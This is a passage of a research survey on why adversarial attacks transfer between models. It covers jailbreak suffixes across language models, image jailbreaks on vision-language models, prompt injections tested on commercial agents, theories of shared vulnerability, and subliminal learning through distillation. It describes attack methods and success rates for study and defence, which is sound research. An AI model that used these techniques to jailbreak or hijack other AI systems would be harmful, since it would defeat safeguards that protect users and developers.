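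A transfer rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model complies when no suffix is added. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) found that transferred suffixes worked on 17% of requests to GPT-4 and 15.5% of those to GPT-3.5, compared with 9% on Llama 2. It concludes that the suffixes exploit fundamental weaknesses shared across architectures. But Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 complied with 8% of harmful requests without any attack. If the rate was similar here, about half of the 17% could be explained without the suffixes. The lower rate on Llama 2 may also just mean that Llama 2 refuses more firmly.

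### When other researchers looked for transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the 2023 claim on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. They also found that some models resisted triggers much better than others. "Universal" in the title means working on every model, which differs from its meaning for image perturbations. The results refute the idea that a suffix built on one model can be expected to jailbreak others, which the near-zero success rates for Claude 2 in Zou and colleagues' table had already given reason to doubt. They don't show that suffixes never transfer.

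Those differences make any failure harder to interpret. *AnchorRep* reports that suffixes built directly on Mistral succeeded on 77% of requests, while suffixes built directly on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 5%, which the paper attributes to Meta's safety training. If an attacker with full access to Llama-3-8B fails 95% of the time, a failed transfer to that model is little evidence that it lacks the source model's weakness. The search method may be unable to find the weakness, with or without full access.

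The largest sample comes from Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. On each of four small open models, they built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model. To score the results, they used an AI judge that agreed with human reviewers 98.65% of the time. Success was uneven even within one model. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, some suffixes worked on many requests, and a few suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix carried over from one to the other.

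Ball and colleagues found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama. This asymmetry resembles the one between image encoders.

### Why images fail where words succeed

Many chat models now accept pictures, but Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, mostly failed to find pictures that jailbreak one model and also work on others, despite serious effort. This is unexpected because image attacks transfer well between classifiers. They tested more than 40 open vision-language models, each made of an image encoder, a language model, and a connector that passes the encoder's output to the language model. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and how useful the responses were.

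Every picture the researchers optimized jailbroke the model it was optimized on, for a wide range of requests, but none jailbroke any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model. The researchers then optimized pictures on groups of eight models. Attacking several models together is the standard way to improve transfer, but each picture jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it.

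They did get some transfer when they moved to models that were nearly copies of each other:

- **Same starting point, extra training data.** Four models began with identical parts and identical weights, and three of them learned from additional data. A picture built on the first raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The first model itself scored about 87.5%.
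- **Same model, later in training.** A picture built after one pass through the training data lost its effect as training continued. After three passes the score was about 40%, compared with 30% for the same model without an attack.
- **Eight close relatives.** Pictures built on eight near-copies of a target brought the target almost to the maximum score.

One nearly identical model resisted every attack, including the one built on the eight models similar to it. Its developers had trained the connector alone before training the language model. This suggests that whether an attack transfers depends a good deal on how the connector feeds image information into the language model.

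Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image leaves the attacker too much freedom. They estimate that there are about $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of the usual length, and about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of the size they used. One image could therefore hold a separate exploit for each of eight models without relying on anything the models have in common. Consistent with this, jailbreaking eight models took no more steps than jailbreaking one. But freedom can't be the whole explanation, because perturbations for ordinary classifiers also leave the attacker an enormous number of choices, and they do transfer.

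Gupta and colleagues have a different one. Words mean much the same thing to every language model, because all of them learned from text. A picture, by contrast, reaches the language model as a list of internal numbers, and each model may arrange its internal numbers in its own way. In their idealized case, two networks compute exactly the same function, so every attack on the input transfers, but the internal representation of one is a randomly rotated copy of the other's. An attack that pushes directly on the internal numbers of the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it, and the average size of its effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

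$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

where $H$ is the number of internal values. With 4,096 of them, this comes to roughly 1.2%.

To test the idea, Gupta and colleagues attacked eight language models with prefixes made of embeddings that didn't have to match any real token. The prefixes could jailbreak the models they were built on but had almost no effect on other models with representations of the same size. Both this explanation and the freedom explanation predict that result, since an unrestricted list of numbers offers far more options than a list of words. Comparing text and pictures on the same models is a better test. Gupta and colleagues took 16 vision-language models from the suite that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, built text suffixes on two at a time, and tried them on the other 14. With a single suffix, some of those 14 complied with every request and others with none. So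 these models do share weaknesses, though inconsistently, and an attacker can exploit them more easily with text than with a picture. Gupta and colleagues did get some picture jailbreaks to transfer, but only between models whose internal representations were closely aligned.

Schaeffer and colleagues cite an earlier attempt at image attacks other than jailbreaks, built on two vision-language models at once, that also failed to transfer. But altered images do make closed multimodal systems misdescribe pictures, as the previous section showed. Causing a misdescription requires corrupting only the image encoder's output, and encoders resemble one another, whereas overcoming a refusal requires steering the language model behind the encoder.

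### Transfer to newer models

The tests of transfer to the most recent commercial models use prompt injections. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user attempts, a prompt injection comes from someone else, who hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Hofer and colleagues built injections on Qwen3-4B, with optimized strings before and after the hidden instruction, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. They included only task pairs and runs in which the injection had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, for injections built for one task and for injections built to work across tasks.

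| Model | Built for one task | Built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

Within the Qwen family, a string found on a 4-billion-parameter model kept about half or more of its effect on a version nearly 60 times as large, at least when the researchers had built it for many tasks. Outside the family, it kept almost none. The four closed models tested date from 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, but the results are far below the 30% to 50% that a single suffix achieved on several commercial models in 2023.

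Models from different developers may still share exploits of this kind. Each string came from one small source model, and with images, using many source models instead of one made a large difference. The closed models also resist direct attacks. Hofer and colleagues' best method, which could query GPT-5 and revise its attack over a few rounds, succeeded in only 4.7% of runs. GPT-5 was still far from safe, since when the researchers built the attack four times and ran each version six times, at least one run succeeded on 30% of the task pairs. Transfer to Gemini was low but not negligible, which the researchers take as a sign that Gemini may have more in common with Qwen than the other closed models do.

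That best method, TAP, uses readable text rather than nonsense strings. One language model writes the text, which typically poses as an urgent order from an authority, and revises it according to how the target responds. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time, compared with 24% for the gradient-based attack. Readable injections exploit a model's readiness to follow instructions, which any useful agent needs to some degree. Gemma3-4B, another small open model, resisted injections better than Qwen, possibly in part because it was worse at following complicated instructions.

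This makes readable attacks a more promising candidate for a weakness that unrelated models share. But Hofer and colleagues built their attacks separately for each target, so their results can't show whether one text works on several models. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* tested this with jailbreaks on older models. Readable attacks transferred to Phi-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 7.5% to 9.5% of requests. These rates varied less across the three models than the rates for suffixes did, but they were lower than the suffix rates on both OpenAI models.

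## Why do attacks transfer between separately trained models?

Suppose two classifiers each take 1,000 numbers as input, multiply each by a weight and add the results to get a score. Every weight has size 0.05, but some are positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the first model's weights shifts each input value by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers that model's score. Each shift lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so all 1,000 shifts lower it by 5.

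The second model gets the same altered input. Wherever its weight has the same sign as the first model's, the shift lowers its score too, and wherever the signs differ, the shift raises it. If the signs agree for 80% of the weights, 800 shifts lower the score and 200 raise it, for a net fall of 3. If they agree for only 50%, the shifts cancel and the score doesn't move. When a share $p$ of the signs agree, the score moves by

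$$\epsilon m n (2p - 1),$$

where $\epsilon m n$ is, as before, the effect on the model that the attack was built on. Even 60% agreement moves the score by 1, about six times as much as random shifts of the same size typically would. Two models can therefore share an exploit without being close copies.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this linear account of transfer. They hypothesized that neural networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, and that this classifier stays much the same when trained on different subsets of the data. If so, the models have similar weights, attacks on one model work on another, and the models should often make the same wrong guess.

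To test the linear account, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network that read handwritten digits, then showed the altered digits to a linear model and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored template and is far from linear. When the deep network and the linear model both misread a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. The gap supports the linear account, but 54.3% is far above the roughly 11% expected from guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. Another possible explanation is that some digits look like certain others, so any model trained on them tends to confuse the same pairs.

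The RBF network also differed in its confidence. The fast gradient attack made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. So even when an attack fools a differently built model, the model's low confidence can signal that something is wrong. However, RBF networks generalized poorly, and attempts to train deep ones failed.

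*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the main assumption of the linear account. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. Read strictly, the linear account requires an image and its altered version to lie in the same region. In practice they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which refutes the strict version. A looser version may still hold, because the effects of small changes can add up across many regions if the slope points roughly the same way in each, and the number of regions doesn't measure how much the slope changes.

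Either way, the arithmetic leaves open why two models' weights should agree in the first place.

### Fragile patterns that really do predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks transfer because models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns, which predict the right label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the input. Training optimizes only for accuracy, so a model uses these patterns along with the ones people notice.

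In their definition, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image looks. Suppose there are two categories, with the label $y$ equal to 1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to match the label,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0,$$

and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.$$

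A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small change to the input can make it point to the wrong one. For example, if a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, an attacker who can shift it by 0.1 does no real harm. But if it averages 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, the same shift reverses it. A model that adds up hundreds of such weak signals can be very accurate but also very easy to fool.

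To show that real image collections contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the fragile patterns matched the labels:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on normal photographs.
2. Give each training photograph a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every category to another one.
3. Perturb the photograph slightly until the classifier gives it the new label.
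4. Store the altered photograph with the new label.
5. Train a new classifier on these photographs alone, then test it on normal ones with their correct labels.

The perturbations are nearly invisible, so the training set looks mislabelled to a person. For example, a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". If the perturbations were meaningless noise, a model trained on this set should do no better than chance on normal photographs. The table gives the percent accuracy on normal photographs for CIFAR-10 (small images in ten categories) and a restricted version of ImageNet.

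| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, new labels at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most convincing, even though its numbers are lowest. Under the fixed rule, every frog picture is labeled "truck", so a model that learned from what people can see would call normal frogs trucks and score below chance. The model scored 43.7%, so it must have relied on patterns that people don't see. The random version is weaker evidence, because perturbing an image towards "truck" may add a faint trace of features that people do recognize. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the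 fixed-rule set to exclude this explanation.

Ilyas and colleagues then tested the link with transfer by training five network designs on a fixed-rule set built with a ResNet-50. The designs that classified normal photographs more accurately after this training were also fooled more often, when trained ordinarily, by attacks built on the ResNet-50. The theory predicts this, but five designs is a small sample, and a design that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for some other reason.

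How far this explanation reaches depends on what the fragile patterns are. If they are accidents of one dataset, such as traces of how people gathered or compressed the photographs, a mind that learned from other data would not share them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Any mind that learned about cats by looking at them might then pick up some of the same patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) doubts that the patterns are useful in the ordinary sense, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. If this doubt is right, the shared weakness may be specific to models that learned by matching images to labels.

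### Attacks built not to transfer

A reply by Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features. Nakkiran attacked one small ResNet while using ten others as a check. At each step, the method changed the image to push the first network towards a chosen wrong label and to keep the other ten on the right one. In symbols, it minimized

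$$L(f, x, y_{\text{wrong}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[L(f_i, x, y)],$$

where $L$ is the loss, $f$ is the network under attack and the $f_i$ are the other ten.

The resulting images fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. An ordinary attack with the same limit on the change to each pixel fooled the first network 99.6% of the time and the new one 52.1%. So the first network had some weaknesses that the new one shared and others that it didn't, and an attacker could use either kind to fool the first network on nearly every image.

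Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on images from the ordinary attack scored 23.7% on normal photographs. One trained on the non-transferring images scored 2.5%, well below chance, because it had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels. The non-transferring perturbations did not help it recognize normal photographs.

He also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image was all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. A simple rule solves this task and resists very large perturbations. A network trained on it was robust after a single pass through the data. But once the network had memorized the wrong labels too, changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image, so overfitting was enough to create the weakness.

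Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also argued that Nakkiran's findings strengthen their account of transfer, since a new network learned nothing from the images that didn't transfer. They have a point, although part of the result follows from the method. It's not very surprising that a perturbation that fools none of ten similar networks also fails to fool an eleventh. It is more surprising that removing what fooled the ten also removed what a new network could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) has since adopted the distinction, and uses "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

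### Features that have to share space

Neither account so far describes what happens inside a network when an attack succeeds. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the fact that networks keep track of more features than they have internal dimensions. A network represents each feature as a direction in its internal space. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap. This is called superposition. When feature $i$ is active with strength $a_i$ along direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ (of length 1), the network's reading of feature $j$ is

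$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i).$$

Other features interfere with the reading of each feature. For example, with seven features spaced evenly around a circle, fully activating one adds 0.62 to the reading of each of its neighbours. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference stays manageable. An attacker can slightly activate many features, in a combination that never occurs naturally, so that the interference adds up.

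Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task where they could calculate the best attack from the directions that represented each feature. A standard search found attacks that closely matched the calculated ones. When they gave the network enough dimensions to keep all its features at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial example.

They then varied the data and measured how well attacks transferred between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. 5% of attacks transferred when features occurred independently, 33% when they occurred in linked pairs, and 98% when a single pattern governed which features tended to occur together. This is because a network benefits from separating features that often occur together. Independent features can be arranged in many ways, so each network arranges them differently. Strong correlations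 leave only one good arrangement, apart from rotations of the whole, which don't affect which input changes work best as attacks.

As with the self-driving planners, sharing a task was not enough for attacks to transfer. The networks also had the same design and reached over 95% accuracy, yet in one condition they shared almost no exploits. Transfer depended on how tightly the data constrained the solution. These transfer rates come from very simple networks, though. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. Overlaps between categories predicted the shape of attacks well when that layer had 2 dimensions for ten categories (correlation 0.89), but poorly when it had 10 (0.16). They conclude that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability but not necessary.

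### Does geometry make shared weaknesses unavoidable?

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives limits that hold however a classifier works. The proof makes assumptions only about the images. It assumes that each image is generated by drawing $d$ independent numbers from a bell curve and passing them through a smooth function. Smooth means that a small change in the $d$ numbers changes the image by at most $L$ times as much.

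A classifier divides the space of these $d$ numbers into regions, one for each label. When $d$ is large, a typical point lies far from the centre, at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$. But if no region holds more than half of the total probability, most points lie within a distance of about 2 of a boundary, whatever the shapes of the regions. The share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of size at most $\eta$ is therefore at least

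$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

For $\eta = 2L$ this comes to 83%. If $L$ is 1 and a typical image has size $\sqrt{d}$, such a perturbation is about 20% of the image's size when $d$ is 100, and 2% when $d$ is 10,000.

A second theorem covers transfer. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of images, then a single perturbation of the same size changes the answers of both on at least

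$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2} - 2\delta$$

of images, again with a mild condition on how large any one category can be. Two classifiers that disagree on 5% of images would have a shared perturbation of size $2L$ for at least 73% of them.

This theorem doesn't establish that all minds share exploits, although it looks like the strongest support for that claim because it doesn't depend on design, training or data. It falls short for two reasons. First, it shows that a shared perturbation exists for each image, but not that an attacker could find it by studying only one of the classifiers. Second, it applies to every way of labelling images, including the correct one. If its assumptions hold, a small change can turn a picture that really shows one thing into a picture that really shows another. A mind that changes its answer in that case is right to do so, so the change isn't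 an exploit.

The third shortfall is the gap between the theoretical limit and practice. On CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a perturbation 10% of the image's size is enough to fool a classifier on a quarter of images. Two ordinary networks needed only about 0.02%, and one with adversarial training needed 0.2%. That makes them 50 to 500 times more fragile than the geometry requires. Fawzi and colleagues think their limit is probably loose, so a better proof might close some of the gap, but something about what the networks learned has to explain the rest.

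Fawzi and colleagues note that if small perturbations can't fool people, natural images must break one of their assumptions, for example because no smooth function of very many independent numbers could produce them.

### Similar insides or similar behaviour?

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides the best evidence on what predicts transfer between language models. The study tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 10,329 jailbreak prompts made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and an AI judge scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. A prompt's strength on a model was the average score of its ten answers. The prompt counted as successful if at least one answer scored at least half the maximum.

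To compare two models' internal representations, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal numbers about four-fifths of the way through each network. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity score is the overlap between the two models' lists,

$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|},$$

where $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of all such pairings in each model. If the lists share about 44 of their 100 entries, the score is 0.28. By chance they would share about one.

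The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Every very similar pair shared jailbreaks, and so did some dissimilar pairs. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A correlation like this could come from many things that related models have in common, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in some of the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The training data included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests. When a Qwen model imitated a Gemma model, its similarity score to Gemma rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks built on the Qwen model then worked better on the Gemma model. Two other pairings gave similar results.

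Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit shared representations. The imitation experiment is good evidence that greater similarity causes more transfer, but it doesn't show which kind of similarity is responsible, because imitation changes both a model's behaviour and its internal representations.

Work by Gupta and colleagues suggests that similar behaviour matters more than similar internals for attacks on the input. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. Perturbations of the input worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the ones they were built on. Perturbations of the internal activations mostly failed to transfer, except sometimes at the first layer, where the networks had probably diverged least. The ten models evidently computed similar functions with incompatible internals, and similar functions are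 enough for an attack on the input to transfer.

Attacks on the internals did transfer between models that started out as the same network. Gupta and colleagues made 13 versions of one Llama model through short additional training, and jailbreaks made of internal numbers often worked as well on the other versions as on the one attacked. On a direct comparison of internal numbers, where 1 means pointing the same way, every pair of versions scored above 0.9, while pairs of independently developed models scored below 0.05. But some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that ignores rotations. This disagreement between measures complicates any claim that models are becoming alike.

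### Are models becoming more alike?

If similarity between models drives transfer, it matters whether models are becoming more similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they are. They found that as vision models and language models grow, they increasingly agree on which things are alike, even though one kind learns from images and the other from text. They hypothesize that these models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. If so, the same attacks might work on different future models simply because those models had all learned the same world well. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds the prediction that, if brains share this representation, larger models should match brain activity more closely.

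*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to. Other researchers doubt the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger models can score as more similar for reasons unrelated to what they learned, and that picking the best match among many layers also inflates the scores. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared after this correction. Larger models still increasingly agreed on which items are closest to a given item, though not on how far apart they are.

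In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues showed that the way the correction treats the best match among layers could itself have removed the trend. They regard overall convergence as an open question. Both analyses still find agreement on neighbours, the kind of similarity that Angell and colleagues linked to shared jailbreaks.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, representations were most alike in the layers that process the input, and the similarity did not extend to how the models reasoned. Untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA score of 0.864 compared with 0.612, so some of the similarity must come from the shared transformer design. CKA is one of the overall similarity measures whose reliability is disputed, so the exact numbers may not mean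 much. Still, without an untrained baseline, researchers could easily mistake the effects of a shared design for evidence that models understand the world in the same way.

### Which explanations reach a mind of a different design?

The explanations make different predictions for a mind that differs only in design and for one that also learns from different data.

| Explanation | Different design, same data | Different design, unrelated data |
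|---|---|---|
| Roughly linear responses | Transfer if the other mind is also roughly linear | None unless the weights still agree |
| Fragile but useful patterns | Transfer if the other mind can learn the patterns | Transfer only if the patterns belong to the world, not the dataset |
| Bugs in one set of weights | None | None |
| Superposition | Transfer if the other mind also has to compress, and the data leave few good arrangements | Transfer only if features occur together in the same ways |
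| Geometry of the inputs | Shared perturbations exist if the two mostly agree on labels | The same |
| Converging representations | Transfer if convergence doesn't depend on design | Transfer if all good learners converge |

Most of the evidence concerns the first case, and it suggests that data plays an important role. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that attacks built on neural networks also fool classical classifiers, which use image measurements that people designed by hand. Those classifiers don't learn their features as a neural network does, so models don't have to learn the same internal features for attacks to transfer, although the classical classifiers did still learn which measurements go with which labels.

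A model's design also affects transfer, and how much depends on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attack methods on programs that detect faked images. Transfer depended more on whether the two detectors used the same underlying network for one method, and more on shared pretraining and training data for the other. This suggests that several of the explanations can be right at once, for different attacks on the same models.

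Defences can also make models with different designs more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image classifiers were sensitive to. It found almost no similarity between ordinary classifiers but consistent similarity between adversarially trained ones, even across designs. Between adversarially trained models, a simple attack transferred about as well as one designed for transfer. This fits the earlier suggestion that adversarial training first removes the weaknesses a model doesn't share with others. If so, a mind under strong pressure to be robust might have fewer weaknesses but share a larger proportion of them with other such minds.

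Evidence for the second case is much thinner. The closest evidence comes from the experiments with planted correlations, which show that the structure of the data alone can force separate networks into the same arrangement. A mind that learned about the same world from different data would encounter many of the same correlations. But those networks all had the same design and learned from the same kind of data, so the experiments can't show how different a mind's design or data could be before the shared exploits disappeared.

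## How independent are the models that fail together?

Zou and colleagues built one of their jailbreak suffixes using four Vicuna and Guanaco models, all of which are versions of Meta's LLaMA with further training on conversations. Because the four models belong to one family, a suffix that works on all of them is much weaker evidence about minds in general than one that works on four unrelated models.

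Commercial chatbots are less closely related, but their developers train them on overlapping collections of web text, use variations on the same transformer design, and teach them to refuse much the same requests. Developers may also start a new version from an older one's weights, and they train some models on the outputs of others.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Zou and colleagues describe Vicuna, which learned from ChatGPT's answers, as "in some sense" a distilled version of GPT-3.5. Researchers already knew that image attacks transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. Because Vicuna's link to GPT-3.5 could have raised the success rate on GPT-3.5, Zou and colleagues warned against concluding from their results that newer models were becoming more robust. Claude 2 may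 have looked safer partly because nobody had built the attack on a model that imitated it.

They proposed making similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks on Claude and GPT-4 improved. They also report something close to this test, in which suffixes built on LLaMA models that had learned from Claude's outputs did better than suffixes from their other sources. But that result is an average over several target models, and the distillation explanation predicts a gain on Claude in particular.

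The experiment by Angell and colleagues is closer to the proposed test. After a source model learned to imitate a target model's harmless answers, jailbreaks transferred better from the source to the target. The gain held for both known jailbreaks and new suffixes built on the imitator. It can't have come from copying the target's refusals, because the imitator never saw them. When one Llama model imitated another, their similarity hardly changed, perhaps because they had already learned from the same data or from each other.

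Distillation can't easily explain all of the transfer, because suffixes built on Vicuna also worked on Google's PaLM 2, whose outputs Vicuna had not been trained to imitate. Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be normal among language models trained on similar sources.

### A preference that passes through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can inherit a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They call this subliminal learning, and their paper has since appeared in *Nature*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

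1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. Train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat". In the original experiments, this generally happened only when the student and the teacher had started as the same model.

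This result separates the effect of lineage from the effect of the data. If the numbers contained a message about cats that any model could learn, a student from another family should learn it too. The numbers can't be the whole explanation if only a student with the teacher's starting weights picks up the preference.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared start helps. Suppose the teacher's love of cats amounts to a small change $\Delta$ in its parameters, and let $J$ be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta$. A student that starts from the original model and learns to reproduce those outputs will move in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. How far this takes it along $\Delta$ depends on

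$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0.$$

So imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the teacher's parameters, or at least not away from them. A student with unrelated weights has a different $J$, so its changes need not have anything to do with cats.

Several later experiments had similar results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would pass between two open models, Qwen and OLMo. None passed from OLMo to Qwen, and the largest gain in the other direction was 1.3 percentage points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead. A teacher model that was very good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and a student built on the same model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for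 its control.

But the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues argue that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They found that training all the weights could also pass on a preference for cats, but it needed far more data. With 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. They also found weak transfer between different base models, so a shared starting model may not be strictly necessary.

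*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the most systematic test, which used small models whose full training history is public and changed one shared property at a time. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference than every control student, and the median increase among them.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among them (points) |
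|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same trained model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights, but not data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not initial weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same trained model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights, but not training text | 37 | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text, but not initial weights | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37 | 2.5 |

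Some transfer occurred in every condition, even between Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design. It was much stronger when teacher and student came from the same fully trained model. Sharing only the random initial weights preserved a small part of the effect, and in OLMo it mattered no more than sharing the text. Lineage here therefore mostly means sharing the result of a whole training run.

Any model may also be able to pick up part of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers with the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical models in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of finished text, identical pairs had no consistent advantage.

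Subliminal learning changes a model through training rather than through a single input, so it isn't a transferable attack. But it does show that related models can respond alike to material that has little effect on other models. Research on subliminal learning also shows how easily researchers can misjudge whether models are independent. Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different initial weights had the same ones, and they had to train replacements.

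### Changing the data, design and starting weights separately

An experiment on attacks could follow the same plan. Researchers would train pairs of models that share training data, design, starting weights, or some combination of these, then build attacks on one model in each pair and test them on the other. They would need several pairs per condition, since a single pair might be unusual. Two of the eight combinations of shared and unshared factors are impossible, because models with different designs can't have identical starting weights.

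Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, did most of this for three kinds of medical image, training two network designs on separate halves of each collection. All the networks had different random starting weights. The table gives the target's score, the chance that it rates a diseased image as more suspicious than a healthy one. Guessing would score 0.5.

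| What source and target shared | Eye scans | Chest X-rays | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Design and training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Design only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Training images only | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Neither | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

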